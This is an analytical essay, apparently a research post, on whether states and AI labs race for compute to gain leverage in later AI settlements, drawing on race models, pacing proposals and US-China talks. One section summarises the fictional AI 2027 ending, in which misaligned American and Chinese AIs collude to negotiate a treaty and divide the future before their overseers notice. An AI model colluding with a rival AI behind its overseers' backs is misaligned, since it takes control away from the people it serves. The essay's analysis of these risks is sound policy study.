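If each maker's say in a joint AI project depends on how many computers it brings, a company or state that expects such a project has a reason to buy computers beforehand. The same incentive can arise before a treaty limiting AI, a deal to share its benefits, or an agreement between one maker's superintelligence and a rival's. If the terms depend on the parties' strength, each party gains by arriving with more computing power, better models or a greater ability to do harm.

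States and AI companies are racing now for a better place in a later bargain only if they expect a settlement, believe that relative strength will shape it, and build more than they otherwise would because of that belief. We can't tell this from the size of a build-up, because a party may arm as much for a war as for a settlement, and a company that expects neither may spend as much to win customers.

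### When second place is worth something

The race model behind Bova and colleagues' work on the windfall clause comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, s, which lies between 0 and 1. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to any other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

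Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it can also describe how the teams share the prize. If the winner gets 80% and the loser 20%, the loser's share is worth a quarter of the winner's, so e is 0.75. If they split the prize equally, e is zero.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To catch up, the other team would have to choose a safety level of s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it on average, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader is secure when these are equal, which gives

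s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The table applies this to different divisions of the prize. The last column averages over all possible gaps when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Winner's and loser's shares | e | Risk of disaster if the leader is ahead by 0.2 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-0 | 1 | 80% | 42% |
| 80-20 | 0.75 | 73% | 33% |
| 67-33 | 0.5 | 60% | 23% |
| 60-40 | 0.33 | 40% | 16% |
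| 50-50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With five teams instead of two, the average risk in the winner-take-all case rises from 42% to 67%, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also find that the risk is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, both would choose full safety in every row.

The model fixes these shares before the race, but in a power-weighted settlement they would depend on the size of the lead. Suppose instead that both teams have a working AI when they bargain, that a disaster at either ruins both, and that each 0.1 of lead moves 10% of the prize to the faster team. Two equally capable teams then each choose a safety level of one half, so the overall risk of disaster is 75%. That is still better than winner-take-all, where equally capable teams choose no safety at all.

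In this variation, the prospect of a bargain makes close races safer, but it makes races riskier when one team is far ahead, because the team behind still has a reason to compete. With a capability gap of 0.9, the leader in a winner-take-all race runs only a 10% risk, since its rival can hardly catch up. When shares of the prize depend on the size of the lead, the leader runs a 20% risk and the laggard an 80% risk, because each can still gain another 10% of the prize by cutting its safety by 0.1.

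*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage but a catastrophe would harm everyone. In the model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is in a country's interest. It argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning.

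### Negotiating from strength

Some advocates of an American lead give a later deal as a reason for it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win decisively. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner expected China to agree because it would know that it couldn't win.

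Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would scale up AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its worst adversaries did better by accepting its terms than by competing. In bargaining terms, the coalition would worsen its adversaries' disagreement point until they accepted a modest offer.

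Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states the motive most directly. It calls a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. It suggests that tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large. It also rejects the idea that either side can cross a finish line and win for good, so it describes something closer to a struggle over shares than a winner-take-all contest.

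The same document gives reasons for leading that have nothing to do with a deal, such as preventing automated repression and keeping a military advantage. A close race would also pressure companies to skip safety work. Other arguments for chip controls rely only on reasons like these. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during a critical period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

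American officials have mostly described the race as winner-take-all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to race even if they expect no later bargain.

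China has a different kind of leverage because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. After new American tariffs in April 2025, it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and other products. It announced wider restrictions in October, and the White House hurried to calm the dispute. Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025) reports that Chinese negotiators came away confident in rare earths as leverage. Restricting exports doesn't improve China's AI, but it lowers what the United States gets without an agreement. Even here the motive isn't clear, since the Atlantic Council thinks the October restrictions were probably part of a long-running plan to control the industry.

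Some people who want a deal also criticize the advice to race for leverage. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but argues that cooperating with China would serve American interests better, partly because AGI may not be controllable. A country that won the race but couldn't control its AGI could end up with no leverage in a later bargain.

### Sabotage in place of a lead

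In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a decisive lead may be unattainable because rivals wouldn't allow it. A state that saw another making a bid for AI dominance could sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the great powers were already in it.

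Such a standoff would reduce the reward for leading. Suppose the United States would certainly win the race and take everything without interference, but China has an 80% chance of stopping the American project through sabotage, which would leave each side with half. The United States then expects 60% of the total from racing, and China expects 40%. If sabotage were certain to work, a settlement based on what each side expects from racing would give each half, however large the American lead.

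But the incentive to arm would remain. Each extra ten percentage points in China's chance of successful sabotage is worth 5% of the total to China, and hardening the data centres is worth as much to the United States. Both would also need to know when a rival had begun a bid for dominance. *The New Indian Express* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A state that can't tell the difference might attack too early or wait too long.

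*The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), a RealClearWire opinion article, claims that the United States could prevent China or anyone else from building superintelligence. It proposes using this ability in negotiations and calls it the "stick" that would enforce a deal. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, describe a balance in which each side can stop the other. If only one side can stop the other, it can set most of the terms.

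### The settlement in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a fictional scenario written as a forecast. In one of its two endings, the United States and China let their AIs direct a huge military build-up. The AIs then negotiate a treaty whose main provision is a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to put peace ahead of either nation's interests.

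Neither AI has the goals its makers intended. The Chinese AI accepts the deal because its values will get some weight in the successor, while refusing might start a war in which it would lose out. The two AIs divide the future between themselves before the people overseeing them realise that it could be divided.

This is close to a value handshake, and Alexander also wrote the essay about the paperclip and thumbtack makers. The story points to a risk in racing for leverage, though it isn't evidence that AIs would behave this way. In it, the AIs collect the shares even though governments pay for the weapons. A state that builds up its AI to get better terms benefits only if the AI bargains for the state's goals.

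### Pacing and relative position

Several proposals and agreements that appeared in 2026 could affect a later bargain. A proposal or agreement that freezes the existing order removes the reward for further building if everyone expects the freeze to last, while one that bases its terms on strength rewards those who build first.

Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Dario Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He promised that Anthropic would take the first step alone, and argued that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage or the American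 lead.

That would roughly freeze the order among American companies. One critic, Karpf (2026), pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Another, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, complained that such rules would let the leading companies keep others from joining them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

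Depending on its terms, a freeze on computing power could reward companies for buying more before it starts. Suppose that two companies own 60 and 40 units and agree to freeze their shares of the total at whatever they are when next year begins. If the smaller company buys 20 units before then and the larger buys none, the smaller gets half. Japan's early start on cruisers similarly helped it at the London naval conference. A limit based on last year's computers would remove this incentive, though companies that expected another agreement would still build for that one.

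Amodei's proposal would have the United States slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time, according to *The New Indian Express*. The newspaper describes four levels of possible coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei combined pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake.

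In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's state-run *Global Times* calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. One would expect this response from a party asked to accept a worse position before it bargains. *The New Indian Express* cites a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when its chip supply falls.

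In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

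The effect of a waiting period on relative position depends on who has to wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the 14-day rule as covering each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law applied this only to the best model anywhere, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could gain up to 90 days with each generation. If the law applied to each company's own best model, every company would have to wait and the order would stay the same. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies in either case.

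Anthropic's training delay may weaken its position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that cared only about its place in a later bargain would be unlikely to delay unless it gained something else by doing so. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

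The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September has less effect on the race. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might make the companies more careful, but they don't limit anyone's computing power or base anyone's rights on it.

### Washington and Beijing

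The talks between the two governments have also not addressed their relative position so far. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on what the Americans call "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

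Owning more chips doesn't get a country better terms in an incident channel, because both sides want to hear about a runaway AI, whichever of them is ahead. The leaders could therefore agree on these points without settling how strength should count in a later bargain.

A limit on AI would be harder to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says any talks are complicated because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the running example, a party that expects its odds to rise from 40% to 50% gains 8% of the resource by settling after they rise. Anthropic proposes making the American lead so large that China stops expecting to catch up. But if China expects the lead to grow, it has a reason to settle early or to interfere, and the United States has a reason to wait.

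Trump has shown little interest in such a limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he claimed that the United States led in superintelligence, and he rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that he wants a lead so that he can negotiate limits from strength, though a public refusal to negotiate can be a way to seek better terms.

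The Trump administration's handling of chips gives mixed evidence. On 16 November it announced licence requirements to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says that the rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but that Trump had put off tougher limits, saying you don't want to insult China just before you get there. The article also says that he suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

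Delaying a restriction before a summit looks like bargaining, while selling chips only after they have fallen behind looks more like an attempt to keep a lead and earn money from it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China warned of countermeasures and that its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Both governments therefore had something to withhold, but the immediate dispute was about trade and chips, not who would control superintelligence.

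### How to tell the motives apart

Companies and governments may buy the same chips for different reasons. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Even a small chance at revenue on that scale would justify enormous spending by a company that never considered a later deal. A government may buy chips because it fears attack or wants to be first.

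The motives do predict different behaviour:

| Main motive | What the actor would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Build what customers will pay for and release it soon |
| Security | Protect or hide its capabilities, and keep them even if a rival offers a good price |
| Prestige | Pursue visible firsts, including ones with little commercial or military use |
| Leverage | Build whatever the terms will count, show it to the other side before talks, and trade it away for enough in return |

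Public statements are weak evidence because the people who make them have other interests. The argument that America needs a lead to get good terms also supports chip controls that hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. American officials once called weapons "bargaining chips" partly to get them funded. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission needs the same caution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

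Private records would be more informative. If a state or company had valued each additional data centre by what a rival would concede for it, that would be strong evidence of the bargaining motive, especially if the valuation had changed a decision to build. A preference for capabilities that a rival could see over equally useful ones that it couldn't would also be strong evidence.

The clearest test of whether actors are building AI for bargaining leverage would be a change in the terms they expect. If two governments credibly agreed to divide the benefits of AI equally, regardless of what each had built, an actor that wanted leverage would cut its spending, while one that wanted customers or protection would carry on much as before. The agreements of 2026 don't provide this test because none of them includes terms for dividing the benefits.

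Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic have all given a later settlement with China as one reason to lead in AI. But as of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that this reason has made any government or company build more than it would have built for money, security or prestige. Outside fiction, there is also no public sign of a developer preparing its AI to merge with a rival's.
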